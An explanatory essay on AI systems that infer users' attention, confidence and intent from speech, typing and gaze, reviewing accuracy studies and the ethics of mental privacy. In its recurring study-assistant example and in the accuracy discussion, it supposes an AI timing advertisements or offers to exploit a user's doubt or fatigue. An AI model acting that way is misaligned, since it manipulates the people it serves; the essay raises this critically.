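# Ethical limits on AI systems that infer users' cognitive states from behaviour and try to influence them

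## How an AI system models a user's attention, confidence and intent, and acts on the model

Some AI systems estimate users' states of mind from how they speak, type, read or make requests, and then adapt their behaviour to suit. A tutoring program can slow down when a student seems confused, and a writing tool can offer ideas when the user stops typing. The same methods would let a seller time an offer for when a customer is too tired to think it over. Researchers began working on such systems well before chatbots, at first using laboratory sensors. Lately they have used large language models, the neural networks that produce text in products such as ChatGPT.

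Suppose a student works through physics problems aloud with an AI study assistant. The assistant asks which forces act on a man in free fall. The student says "um", pauses, says "um" again and answers "gravity" in a rising voice. The answer is correct, but the assistant estimates from the hesitation that the student has little confidence in it. The assistant might then explain why gravity is the only force, ask for a reason before confirming the answer so that the student has to think, or show an advertisement that promises better marks with the paid version.

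### The basic terms

A *cognitive state* is a passing condition of a person's thinking, such as attention, confusion, confidence, fatigue or intent. The student's doubt about one answer is a cognitive state produced by *metacognition*, a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe monitoring as assessing one's own cognitive states, and control as the resulting decisions about whether to keep searching, verify a claim, change strategy or act. They argue, on theoretical grounds, that people who feel confident or reassured are more willing to leave checking to the AI and to act on a tentative judgement. If so, a system that changes users' confidence also affects how likely they are to check.

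An *interaction trace* is any record left by using a system, such as words, voice, pauses, typing rhythm, clicks, gaze or edits. *State inference* means estimating a cognitive state from these traces without asking the user. The estimate becomes part of a *user model*, which is whatever the system represents about the user. A user model may be a stored profile that an engineer can open and read. It may also exist only in a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a conversation. Reading it then requires special techniques.

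*Steering* means changing what a system says or does to move a user towards a particular belief, choice or behaviour. The term is neutral and covers both an explanation that leads a student to the correct view of gravity and a well-timed advertisement. *Manipulation* is narrower. It is roughly influence that bypasses or impairs a person's capacity to reason and decide, though philosophers dispute where it begins.

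Cognitive states don't last as long as traits such as age or personality. A system that decides in advance how to help a user, from a knowledge test or a demographic profile, treats all of that user's questions alike. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, object that such a system cannot respond when a person tires halfway through or struggles with one hard item. The boundary between states and traits is not sharp, however. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching software that responds to students' feelings, distinguishes momentary states from prolonged ones, like boredom with a topic, and from dispositions, like enthusiasm for a whole subject. A system that logs a user's low confidence every day for a term comes close to recording a trait.

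Thinking is harder to separate from feeling. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, sort mental states into cognitive, affective and conative ones (roughly thoughts, feelings and strivings), which would put intent in a different class from attention. Working systems tend to mix these classes. Confusion, for example, is hard to classify. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, found that researchers had variously called it a full emotion, a "knowledge emotion", an "epistemic emotion", an affective state that falls short of emotion, and a cognitive feeling. They tentatively call it an emotion themselves because it has a distinct feel, shows in a furrowed brow, and arises when new information clashes with what a person already knows. The label matters because whether a rule about "emotion recognition" covers a confusion detector may depend on who classifies confusion.

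### Augmented cognition

In 2001 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme in *augmented cognition*, a field between psychology and engineering that aims to use measurements of a person's state to control the computer they are using. Dylan Schmorrow, who headed the programme, told Avionics (2005) that the goal was computers that "adapt to the cognitive state of warfighters", with noninvasive sensors assessing that state in real time. *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, by St. John, Kobus and colleagues, gives a more modest purpose, which is to make information systems sensitive to what their users can and cannot do.

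*Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) describes a system built at Honeywell that used neurophysiological measurements of a soldier's state to schedule messages to that soldier. The researchers built it because they expected networked equipment to overwhelm individual soldiers with communications.

In 2002, DARPA's plan was to progress from detecting a cognitive state in real time to "manipulating" it, and then to manipulating it autonomously. "Manipulating" was an engineering term for changing a variable, but the plan already combined measuring a mental state with trying to alter it.

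### From trace to response

The soldiers needed body sensors, but many newer systems use only a microphone, a mouse or a text box. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) presents a story-writing tool that covers every step from recording behaviour to responding to it. The tool records typing speed and pauses, deletions and revisions, cursor movements and scrolling. Software summarises these and passes the summary, with the story so far, to a language model, which estimates which of six processes currently occupies the writer: setting goals, generating ideas, organising them, putting them into words, evaluating or revising. Once the writer has stopped typing for a short while, the tool, without being asked, chooses up to three of fourteen kinds of help and prepares suggestions behind a discreet notification.

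To link behaviour to writing processes, the developers had sixteen engineers write short stories in an editor that logged their keystrokes and mouse movements. After ten seconds without activity, the editor asked whether they were stuck. Those who said yes picked the process they were engaged in and said what help they wanted. Systems of this kind usually base the link on people's reports about themselves or other people's judgements of them.

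Designers can estimate a user's state from raw traces in two ways. They can define *features*, measurable quantities such as the length of a pause, and apply a rule or a trained classifier to them. Or they can give a language model the words, or even the recording, and have it estimate the state directly. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) used the second method in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, giving each model the audio and transcript of phone calls to a customer-service centre, with a description of every state it was to score. A rule about pauses is easy to inspect but ignores context. A language model can consider what the caller is talking about, though it may score the same recording differently on a second run.

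Either way the result is uncertain, so someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. If the threshold is too low, the system offers unneeded help and interrupts productive thought, and if it is too high, help comes too late. Liu and colleagues doubt that one threshold can suit everyone, since a pause that signals struggle in one person is ordinary reading in another. Their system, which helps people with knowledge questions in online surveys, tracks mouse movement and electrodermal activity (small changes in the skin's electrical conductance that accompany arousal). It fits a classifier to each respondent and adjusts the threshold during the session. When the classifier's estimate crosses the threshold, a language model offers a clarification or explanation. In a study of 32 people, help timed this way raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%.

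After inferring a user's state, the system chooses a response. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a chatbot that would draw on eye-tracking and brain-wave recordings, and it pairs user states with fixed responses. An overloaded user would get short, simplified summaries, while a distracted user would get brief, direct prompts and pulsing icons to draw their gaze back to the screen.

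A designer can also put a description of the user's state into the language model's input and let the model decide how to adapt, instead of using fixed pairings. *PresenceBench* (2026) reports an exploratory test of this approach. The models gave better replies when they received a description of the user's state, but replies based on the correct state were not reliably better than replies based on a mismatched one. The sample was small, so the test may have missed a real difference. But the improvement may also have come from just telling the model to adapt, in which case a system can seem attentive even though its estimate of the user contributes nothing.

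### Signals of attention, confidence and intent

Gaze is the most direct everyday sign of attention. Eye trackers record where the eyes rest and when they jump back to an earlier line, but they are awkward to use outside a laboratory and raise their own privacy concerns. The browser offers cheaper substitutes by recording how long a passage stays on screen, scrolling, pointer movement, text selection, switches between panes or windows, and periods of inactivity.

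In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records reveal. They asked 62 people to write an announcement or a post with a chatbot, and logged the pointer's position about ten times a second. Afterwards the participants answered multiple-choice questions about the content of their finished drafts. The researchers then tried to predict from the traces which information the participants had taken in. Sustained activity, such as returning to a passage, revising it and checking it against the chat, was more informative than any isolated signal. The researchers describe such traces as indirect and ambiguous. For example, someone who doesn't click for a minute may be thinking hard or may be on the phone.

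People show confidence in what they say and how they say it. According to the research reviewed in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), doubtful speakers tend to answer later, pause more, talk more slowly and end on a rising pitch. Hedging words are a less reliable sign because they express doubt only in some contexts. For example, "I think" expresses doubt in "I think it's gravity" but not in "I think about gravity a lot."

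Keelawat, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *ArguScale*, reduced hesitation and uncertainty to rules that fit in a few lines. Their software processes the talk of several student groups at once and marks notable moments on a teacher's screen. Hesitation requires two disfluencies within one speaker's turn. A disfluency can be a filler such as "um", a sound drawn out for at least 1.5 seconds, or a pause of at least one second inside a sentence or 1.5 seconds between sentences. A single "um" does not count, since people say "um" while looking for a word. For uncertainty, the software compares the top of an utterance's pitch range with its middle:

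12 × log₂(F₉₅ / F₅₀) ≥ 4

Here F₅₀ is the median pitch of the utterance in hertz, F₉₅ is the pitch it exceeds in only 5% of its voiced moments, and the left-hand side is the distance between them in semitones. Four semitones is a rise of about 26%, so a speaker with a median of 200 hertz would have to reach about 252 hertz. The software ignores utterances that it classifies as questions. The physics student, with two "ums" in one turn, would set off the hesitation rule, and the rising "gravity" might set off the uncertainty rule too. Students who are merely less fluent in English, or who habitually end sentences on a high note, would also sometimes set off these rules.

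Even a system that detects doubtful speech perfectly could misjudge how sure a speaker is, because people can sound unsure without being unsure, and the reverse. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, asked speakers how certain they felt and listeners how certain the speakers sounded, and the answers often differed. How certain a student feels matters to a tutor because a student who is wrong but certain probably has a misconception, while one who is right but uncertain has either guessed luckily or lacks confidence. A follow-up question can help to tell which. Typed answers have no pitch, so a designer must use pauses, deletions and rewording instead. These are even weaker evidence of certainty. Yoshida and colleagues use them to judge what a writer is doing, not how sure the writer is.

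Of the three states, intent is the least directly visible in a user's behaviour. The wording of a request reveals part of it, and the order of requests reveals more, but a student who pastes a homework question into a chatbot may want the homework finished or may want to understand it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to infer motives from long records of chats or screen activity. A language model first writes down observations, for instance that a user asked for a more theoretical rewrite and then rejected it as pretentious. Another model groups the observations from one conversation or one day, proposes a motive for each group, and then repeats the process across days.

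The same behaviour can suggest different motives depending on its context. Juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment in someone who is also volunteering for more work, but "productive procrastination" in someone with a pile of unfinished priorities. Inferences about motives can also include value judgements. The system told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad.

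### One estimate, several purposes

A real forerunner of the study assistant is ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that held spoken conversations with college students, which Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) tested in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*. ITSPOKE checked whether each answer was correct and used two classifiers to detect uncertainty and disengagement from the student's voice, wording and context. When a student was right but seemed unsure, it confirmed the answer and then added the explanation it normally gave only for wrong answers. The adaptive versions did not significantly improve learning across all 67 students. Men learned more from the version that responded only to disengagement than from the version that ignored their state, while women showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence of a difference between men and women, because each group had only 7 to 16 people.

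Holding back an explanation can sometimes be the kinder response to doubt. D'Mello and Graesser regard confusion as an inevitable part of effortful learning, and a tutor who removes it at once may also remove the student's reason to think. The advertisement has no such justification, but the company can deliver it with the same microphone, pitch rule and estimate of low confidence, changing only what the assistant does next.

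This is why the ethics of the inference and the ethics of the influence need separate treatment. The first concerns whether the assistant may estimate a student's confidence when the student has not volunteered it, and who may see the estimate. The second concerns what the assistant may do to the student's beliefs and choices once it has the estimate. Either problem can arise without the other. The software that Keelawat and colleagues built does not communicate with students, yet a student may not want every hesitation to appear on a teacher's screen. An assistant that shows everybody the same misleading advertisement influences them badly without inferring anything about them. A student may also welcome an assistant that offers an explanation when it detects doubt, but object strongly if it uses the same estimate to time a sales pitch.

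## How accurately these states can be inferred

Users' concern about state inference should depend partly on how often the estimates are right. Nobody can directly observe a person's confidence or intent, so researchers test the estimates indirectly. They compare them with people's own reports of what they were thinking, or run the system several times on the same recording to see whether its estimate changes. Good results don't prove that an estimate is correct, because people can misreport their thoughts and a system can repeat the same mistake. Bad results are more informative, because conflicting estimates from the same recording can't all be correct.

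### Guessing what chatbot users are thinking

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models. As they chatted, they wrote notes, hidden from the model, on why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The researchers collected 10,174 notes from 2,155 conversations.

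They then had three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, guess the notes from the conversation. For reactions, the models were also given what the user wrote next. Another language model scored how well each guess matched the real note, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (the same meaning). The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. A score of 3 means the guess captured some of the thought but missed its core, and a score of 2 means the connection was vague or incidental.

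Some of the worst guesses were plausible. One user, after getting advice on a quick meal before the gym, wrote that they had no microwave and asked for other suggestions. GPT-5.4 guessed that they were partly dissatisfied, but the user had noted that the advice was detailed, organised and "a really good answer". Another user asked for a three-day exercise plan, received one with unrequested nutrition advice and tips, and then asked for a diet. Gemini guessed that this user was satisfied, but the user had noted, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." In both cases the model took the next request as a sign of how the user felt about the last reply, but people often raise obstacles when they are pleased and ask for more when they are annoyed.

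A low score does not always mean that the assistant would have responded badly. A student getting help with time management added that people at home kept interrupting them. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the student wanted advice on handling interruptions. The student's note was about their own progress. They felt close to a solution and had remembered one more problem. The guess scored 1 because it missed this metacognition, but an assistant acting on the guess would probably have given useful advice.

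Jin and colleagues also tested how much users' own notes on their thoughts helped the three models predict their next messages. The models made predictions first from the conversation alone and then with the notes added. The average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. That is a large relative gain, but the predictions were still poor, since 25 on this scale means only a vague connection and 50 means a partial match. For example, one person learning the piano noted that a reply had too many bullet points. With this note, Gemini predicted a complaint about formatting, but the person didn't mention it and asked about classical music and jazz.

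The nine-point gain may also be an overestimate. The researchers used only notes that a language model had rated as informative. Participants could write their notes at any time, so some may have described a reaction after sending the next message, which may have influenced the description.

The study has other limits, several of which Jin and colleagues acknowledge. People who know they must write down their thoughts may form clearer or more extreme ones, because those are easier to put into words. The notes contain only what people were aware of and willing to report. The participants were mostly young and well educated, as frequent users of AI tend to be. A language model scored each guess, and its scores may differ from a person's, although no model scored its own guesses. The study did not test how well people could guess, so a friend reading the same conversation might have done no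 better. A model's written guess may also leave out information about the user that its activations contain. Researchers can sometimes read this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations.

Still, a system that relies on what users tell it misses a lot. The researchers used a language model to label reactions and found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages.

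### Motives from days of screen activity

Longer observation might reveal more than a single conversation can. Behavior Latticing, Zhao and colleagues' method for inferring motives, can draw on nearly everything a person does on a computer. In their evaluation, software that participants installed took screenshots for at least four days as they typed and clicked. A model transcribed the screenshots and summarised what the person was doing, and other models turned the summaries into statements about motives.

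Nine people rated 174 such statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Half were motives inferred by Behavior Latticing, and half came from an earlier method that mostly records facts, such as that someone was applying for a PhD. Participants judged the motives much more revealing of who they were, with a mean of 1.17 against −0.37, but the motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the facts 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method gains depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion is too strong, since the motives were rated less accurate on average and, with only nine people, a real loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach significance.

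Another problem with asking people to confirm statements about their own motives is that people readily accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. One participant agreed that he was constantly preparing as a way of putting off intellectually difficult tasks, a statement that plenty of students would accept about themselves. The researchers could have tested for the effect by mixing in statements about other people, but each participant rated only statements about themselves.

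A second test avoided part of this problem by measuring whether the inferred motives made an assistant more useful. Twelve other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Some proposals used their inferred motives, and others used only facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the proposals based on motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others. The two kinds scored the same for immediate usefulness. The inferred motives therefore improved the proposals in one respect, but they need not have been correct to do so. A plausible but wrong guess that someone feels anxious about a presentation may still lead to a thoughtful suggestion.

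Some errors came from observing people too briefly. One participant had used the software only during spring break and found that several statements described her as she was that week. Other errors came from reading too much into minor behaviour. The system attributed one woman's social media browsing and personal appointments to pressure at work, but she disagreed. Another participant called some statements "dramatized".

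Participants were most impressed by motives that they had never put into words. One said it "would take a therapist multiple meetings with me" to reach the conclusion in one of the statements. But if a system claims to have found a motive that a person was unaware of, the person's agreement or disagreement is weak evidence about whether the claim is right. They may agree because they recognise something true, or because the statement has persuaded them.

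### Scoring the same call four times

Krzemińska and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the telecommunications company Orange, avoid this difficulty by testing only whether a model scores the same material consistently. They consider people's judgements about such states too unstable to serve as a standard. They divided 15 customer-service calls in Polish, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments, and prepared accurate transcripts themselves so that transcription errors would not affect the comparison. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each scored every segment four times under identical conditions. The 213 metrics ranged from word counts to emotional arousal, frustration and personality traits.

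The researchers measured *test-retest reliability*, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same material agree. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between segments rather than noise between runs. A value of 1 means the model's runs agree exactly, and 0 or below means they agree no better than chance. The researchers called a metric excellent if its intraclass correlation reached 0.9.

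Judged on single scores, 59% of the metrics had excellent reliability in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41% in GPT-4o audio and 22% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 31 of the 213, or about 15%, had excellent reliability in all three. The three models gave nearly the same values for only nine of these 31. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore see its customers' scores change even if the customers themselves are the same. Most kinds of metric became more reliable between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, but average reliability fell from 0.98 to 0.85 for the group that includes personality estimates.

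The figure of 31 also overstates how well mental states were inferred. More than half of those metrics count or measure words, turns and questions, which requires hardly any inference about what the caller is thinking or feeling. A few interpretive metrics passed, including the risk that a call would escalate. Scores for how positive or negative a speaker sounded were also fairly steady, at 0.88 to 0.93. Scores for how much that mood had shifted since the previous turn were close to useless, at −0.03 to 0.25. This is partly because subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, but it matters because an adaptive system is supposed to respond to changes.

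Even for the average pitch of a voice, the three models had reliabilities of 0.51, 0.26 and 0.83, whereas ordinary audio software gives the same pitch each time it processes a recording. Using a language model for the whole task of inference can therefore add noise to quantities that engineers could already measure.

Averaging repeated scores helps a great deal. Let r be the reliability of a single score. If a model scores the same segment k times, averaging preserves the consistent differences between segments but divides the variance of the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then:

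r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For example, a metric with a single-run reliability of r = 0.4 reaches about 0.87 (4 / 4.6) when averaged over ten runs, and needs fourteen runs to pass 0.9. The study's figures follow the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for an employee's empathy had a reliability of 0.37 for one run and 0.70 for the average of four. Averaging raised the number of metrics with excellent reliability in all three models from 31 to 89.

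A metric can be suitable for aggregate analysis but not for acting on one person at one moment. A manager who wants to know whether a new phone menu has made callers more frustrated can average over many runs and many calls, which cancels out much of the noise. A live assistant usually has time for only one pass over one sentence. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two runs is 0.4, the runs will agree about which of two callers is more frustrated only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

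Averaging removes only random error. If a model wrongly scores speakers with a certain accent as frustrated, it may do so on all ten runs, and the average will look reliable. Krzemińska and colleagues state that they tested whether the scores were repeatable, not whether they were correct.

The result may also understate what these models can do. Fifteen calls in one language are a small sample, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and 0.9 in three different models is a demanding standard. A company that used only Gemini 2.5 Flash would have 126 excellent metrics to choose from, but it would have to test the model first and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

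### Attention outside the laboratory

Mind wandering, the drift of attention from a task to unrelated thoughts, takes up about 30% of study time. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) reviews some fifty studies of software that tries to detect it, and reports that no objective behavioural or brain measurement identifies it with certainty. Researchers therefore train and test their detectors on learners' own reports, given either when a prompt interrupts them or when they notice a lapse themselves. Prompts disrupt the learning that the system is meant to support. Unprompted reports depend on learners' metacognition, and people find it hard to notice that their mind has wandered while it is happening.

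Most of the data come from laboratories, where experts can fit electrodes or calibrate an eye tracker. Studies in people's homes have used webcams, which cost less but usually detect mind wandering less accurately. The studies measured performance in different ways, so Bodonhelyi and colleagues did not combine the results into one number.

Headline accuracy figures for such detectors can be misleading. If students' minds wander 30% of the time, software that labels every moment "attentive" is right 70% of the time. A detector that correctly identifies 70% of wandering moments and 70% of attentive ones is also 70% accurate, but in 100 moments it will raise 21 correct alarms and 21 false ones, so half of its interruptions will reach students who were paying attention.

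Webcams can now track gaze roughly in ordinary homes. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a tracker made by their own company, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. The estimated gaze was on average 2.4 centimetres from the target directly after calibration, 3.2 centimetres on a second set of targets, and 3.8 centimetres after three minutes of a game that encouraged head movement. Lines of text on a laptop are often about half a centimetre apart, so the tracker could identify which part of a page someone was looking at but not which line. WebGazer, a widely used free alternative, had about twice the error in a direct comparison.

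The tracker was less accurate for people with glasses in every test, and slightly less accurate for men than for women. It was more accurate when a person's eyes appeared more open, so it may do worst on drowsy people, whom a fatigue detector would most need to measure well. Belopolsky and Perdreau found no reliable difference by age or region, which is encouraging. But this finding concerns only where people look, and a reader's eyes can keep moving over a page while their mind is elsewhere. Any difference between groups in how gaze relates to attention would add to the differences in tracking.

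*What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how the quality of webcam eye-tracking data varies between participants. For video of the face, Bodonhelyi and colleagues warn that expressiveness differs between cultures and individuals. Speech raises the same concern, since less fluent students can trigger the hesitation rule.

The evidence on typing and mouse movement comes from the studies of the story-writing tool, the survey assistant and drafts written with a chatbot, each with at most 62 participants. The survey assistant also relied on skin conductance, which an ordinary computer does not record. Its good results show that its help was useful, but they don't measure how often it correctly identified who was struggling. These studies make it plausible that ordinary computer use reveals something about a person's thinking, but they are too small to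 show how accurate the estimates would be across the range of people who use a popular chatbot.

### The harm in error and the power in accuracy

A wrong estimate can lead a system to give the wrong help. A tutoring system that mistakes careful thought for confusion interrupts it, and an assistant that mistakes an annoyed user for a satisfied one will keep doing what annoyed them. If the system stores its estimates, it can also carry a mistaken label, such as "anxious" or "easily frustrated", into later conversations with that person. Random errors may even out over time, but systematic errors repeatedly affect the same people.

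People may also believe a wrong label. The man who rejected Behavior Latticing's judgement about his cooking had first asked himself, "do I have a problem?" Someone who was less sure of themselves or trusted the software more might have accepted the judgement.

Better inference is largely the remedy for the tutor, but a more accurate estimate is also more useful to anyone who wants to influence the person. Behavior Latticing connected one participant's habit of checking his Instagram likes with his attention to coding rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judges himself by comparison with others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a social media filter could use an insight like this to show such a person fewer boastful posts, but an advertiser could use it to sell him products that promise status. The researchers recognise the danger of surveillance and persuasion, and recommend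 explicit consent and control over what the system collects. Jin and colleagues released their dataset with a notice that rules out using it to build systems that exploit inferred mental states for manipulation. But the dataset has an open licence, so compliance with the notice depends largely on the goodwill of whoever downloads the data.

Accuracy also matters less to some users of these systems than to others. A tutor who misjudges half the class does real damage, but a seller may profit from a detector that is barely better than chance, because a badly timed offer costs almost nothing. Companies may therefore use the technology even when its accuracy is poor.

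If a system infers someone's cognitive state correctly, they cannot object that the estimate is false, as a misjudged person could. They have to argue instead that the system should not have made the estimate or that its owner had no right to use it in that way.

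## Whether inferring a mental state is wrong in itself

Suppose the study assistant correctly estimates that the student doubts the answer "gravity" but does nothing with the estimate. It doesn't change its explanation, show an advertisement or tell a teacher. Any complaint the student still has must be about the inference itself. Several lawyers and philosophers have defended rights that might support such a complaint, though most of them were thinking of brain scanners, and many were also worried about influence.

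### Rights over the mind

*Mental privacy* is a claim to control who learns the contents and condition of one's mind. Its exact definition is unsettled, but *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) defines it broadly as a right not to reveal any unexpressed mental state. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed it as a new human right. The paper starts from the old idea that the mind is a last refuge, because even someone who is locked up can keep their thoughts largely out of a captor's reach. Brain imaging weakens that natural protection. In one experiment the paper describes, people secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and scientists identified their choice from brain activity with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

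Ienca and Andorno open with a line from Milton's *Comus*, in which a captive woman tells a sorcerer that he cannot touch the freedom of her mind. She means that he cannot influence her mind, not that he cannot read it. The literature on *cognitive liberty*, a claimed right to govern one's own mental processes, often fails to separate the two. Ienca, in *On Neurorights*, traces the idea to Richard Boire and Wrye Sententia in the early 2000s. Sententia defined it as a right to control one's own consciousness and called it the basis of nearly every other freedom. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, describes it in BBC Science Focus' *Why your thoughts may not be private for much longer* as "a right to self-determination over our brains", and includes mental privacy and freedom of thought in it.

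The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination in 2014. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, discuss the proposal as part of a case that the law should protect the mind from interference without consent, as it already protects the body. This argument is promising against manipulation but much weaker against inference, because listening to a student say "um" doesn't interfere with the student's mind.

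Inferring people's mental states can reduce their liberty even if the system makes no further attempt to influence them, because people who know that a machine is inferring their mental states may start to censor themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation raised this worry about brain-computer interfaces, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025). Similarly, a student who knows that the study assistant counts hesitations may stop reasoning aloud, and may reason worse as a result. But this argument applies only where people know or suspect that the inference is happening. Secret inference seems worse than open inference, so the case against it has to rest mainly on privacy.

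*Freedom of thought*, unlike cognitive liberty, is already in human rights treaties. Ligthart and colleagues describe it as a right that forbids forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts, and impermissibly altering those thoughts. On the dominant reading it is also absolute, so no public benefit can justify an infringement. Such strong protection is understandable given the abuses people fear. In *The Last Fortress*, an extract from her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany warns of governments that arrest people for thought crimes.

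An absolute right is hard to apply to passing states, however. If "thought" covers every passing doubt, and if inferring a thought counts as forcing someone to reveal it, then nothing could justify a system that infers a driver's drowsiness against the driver's wishes, however many lives it saved. Some scholars avoid this by limiting "thought" to matters such as politics, philosophy and science. Ligthart and colleagues warn against simply assuming that freedom of thought includes mental privacy. They suggest that political opinions may deserve absolute secrecy, while other mental states may not. Courts, for example, oblige witnesses to disclose what they know about a crime. A student's uncertainty about physics fits better under the ordinary right to privacy, which allows exceptions when other interests are strong enough.

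### People read each other all the time

A general right against inference is hard to defend because people have always inferred one another's mental states. A teacher slows down when a student frowns, and a friend doesn't believe a flat "I'm fine". They don't ask permission first, and hardly anyone thinks they should. Patients rightly complain about a doctor who never notices that they have stopped following. Even ordinary conversation requires inference, since understanding a request partly means working out what the speaker wants. A chatbot that made no guess at a user's intent could not respond sensibly to "make this better".

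It isn't wrong for a teacher to infer a student's mental state without permission, so doing this is not wrong in itself. Anyone who objects when an AI system does it has to identify a difference between the two cases and explain why it matters.

The most obvious difference is scale, since a teacher reads thirty students while one company's software could read millions. Yet if reading one student is harmless, it is not clear how reading a million others wrongs that student. Scale matters more because it spreads errors. When one teacher mistakes an accent for hesitation, the next may not, but a widely used model can repeat the mistake in every classroom that uses it. This is a serious objection to the practice as a whole, but it would not apply if the model were accurate. Scale can also mean the amount of material about one person. Software that monitors someone's screen for days, as Behavior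 Latticing does, can combine details that no acquaintance would see together. The closest human equivalent is a private detective, so the comparison with ordinary social perception is weaker here.

Software can also store an estimate indefinitely and copy it, whereas the teacher will have forgotten the frown by the evening. Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of seventeen makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual-reality and augmented-reality headsets, and fitness wearables. Most gave little information about how they stored data, and nine indicated that they shared de-identified or aggregate data with third parties. These are good reasons to worry about records, but not to object to an assistant that estimates a student's confidence, uses the estimate for one reply and deletes it. Therapists also keep notes on their patients' mental states, and the usual response is to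 restrict access to the notes rather than to forbid therapists from noticing those states.

The objection that the inference is one-sided is harder to dismiss. A student can see the teacher watching, read the teacher's face in turn, and try to hide their own doubt. A student using the assistant may not know that it treats a rising pitch as a sign of doubt, or that it monitors pitch at all. People control what others learn about their minds largely by managing what they show, and they can't manage a signal they don't know they are sending. One-way observation by humans often seems objectionable for the same reason. Most people would mind if an interviewer hid a psychologist behind a mirror, even if the psychologist drew only conclusions that the interviewer could have drawn across the table. Telling people about the inference removes some of this objection but not all of it, since a person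 can't easily stop hesitating even when they know that software is measuring their pauses.

The comparison with human behaviour also overstates how comfortable people are with others inferring their mental states. Noticing that a colleague looks tired is fine, but working out from her sick days and her refusal of wine that she is pregnant, when she has told nobody, is prying, even if the person who works it out never mentions it. It is objectionable because she was trying to keep something to herself and someone set out to discover it anyway. This fits the definition of mental privacy as a right over *unexpressed* states, and it is the best support for the view that an inference alone can wrong someone.

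Software is on the prying side of this line more often than people are, because someone decided what it should look for. But a teacher can also train herself to look for confusion, and her students would probably thank her. The purpose of looking can't determine whether an inference is wrong without some idea of what the person wanted to keep private, which is hard for a designer to know. In the study by Jin and colleagues, users recorded far more dissatisfaction in their private notes than they expressed to the chatbot. Some may have been hiding it out of politeness, and others may not have bothered to mention it. To tell which, a system would have to make another inference about the user's mind. The practical alternatives are to ask users, or to rule out certain kinds of inference in advance because most people would want to keep those matters to themselves.

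It also matters who makes the inference. A teacher has a duty to the student, and a friend usually wishes one well, but a company may want something different from what its users want. That difference can harm users even before the company acts on it, so the worry is not only about influence. For example, an employee whose employer knows that she is exhausted is in a weaker position at her next pay negotiation, even if the employer never uses the knowledge, because she now depends on the employer's restraint. Still, the interests of whoever makes the inference matter mainly because they change what a person could reasonably be expected to accept. People would welcome an estimate that they lack confidence from a tutor, but not from a lender.

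These arguments support a limited objection to inferring mental states, but they don't show that it is wrong in itself. People have a reasonable complaint when someone sets out to learn what they were trying to keep to themselves, or infers their mental state by means they don't know about and so can't guard against. The complaint is stronger if the result is kept on file by someone whose interests conflict with theirs. They can waive the complaint by consenting, provided the consent is good enough.

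### The last word on one's own feelings

A different objection is about who has the authority to interpret a user's emotions. A user says she is calm, but the software has labelled her anxious, and its label prevails. R. S. Kim's *Interpretive Authority* (2026) calls what she has lost *affective sovereignty*, defined as the claim that individuals must remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotional states. Kim worries less about a single wrong label than about a fluent system that repeats one interpretation until the user finds it hard to imagine another.

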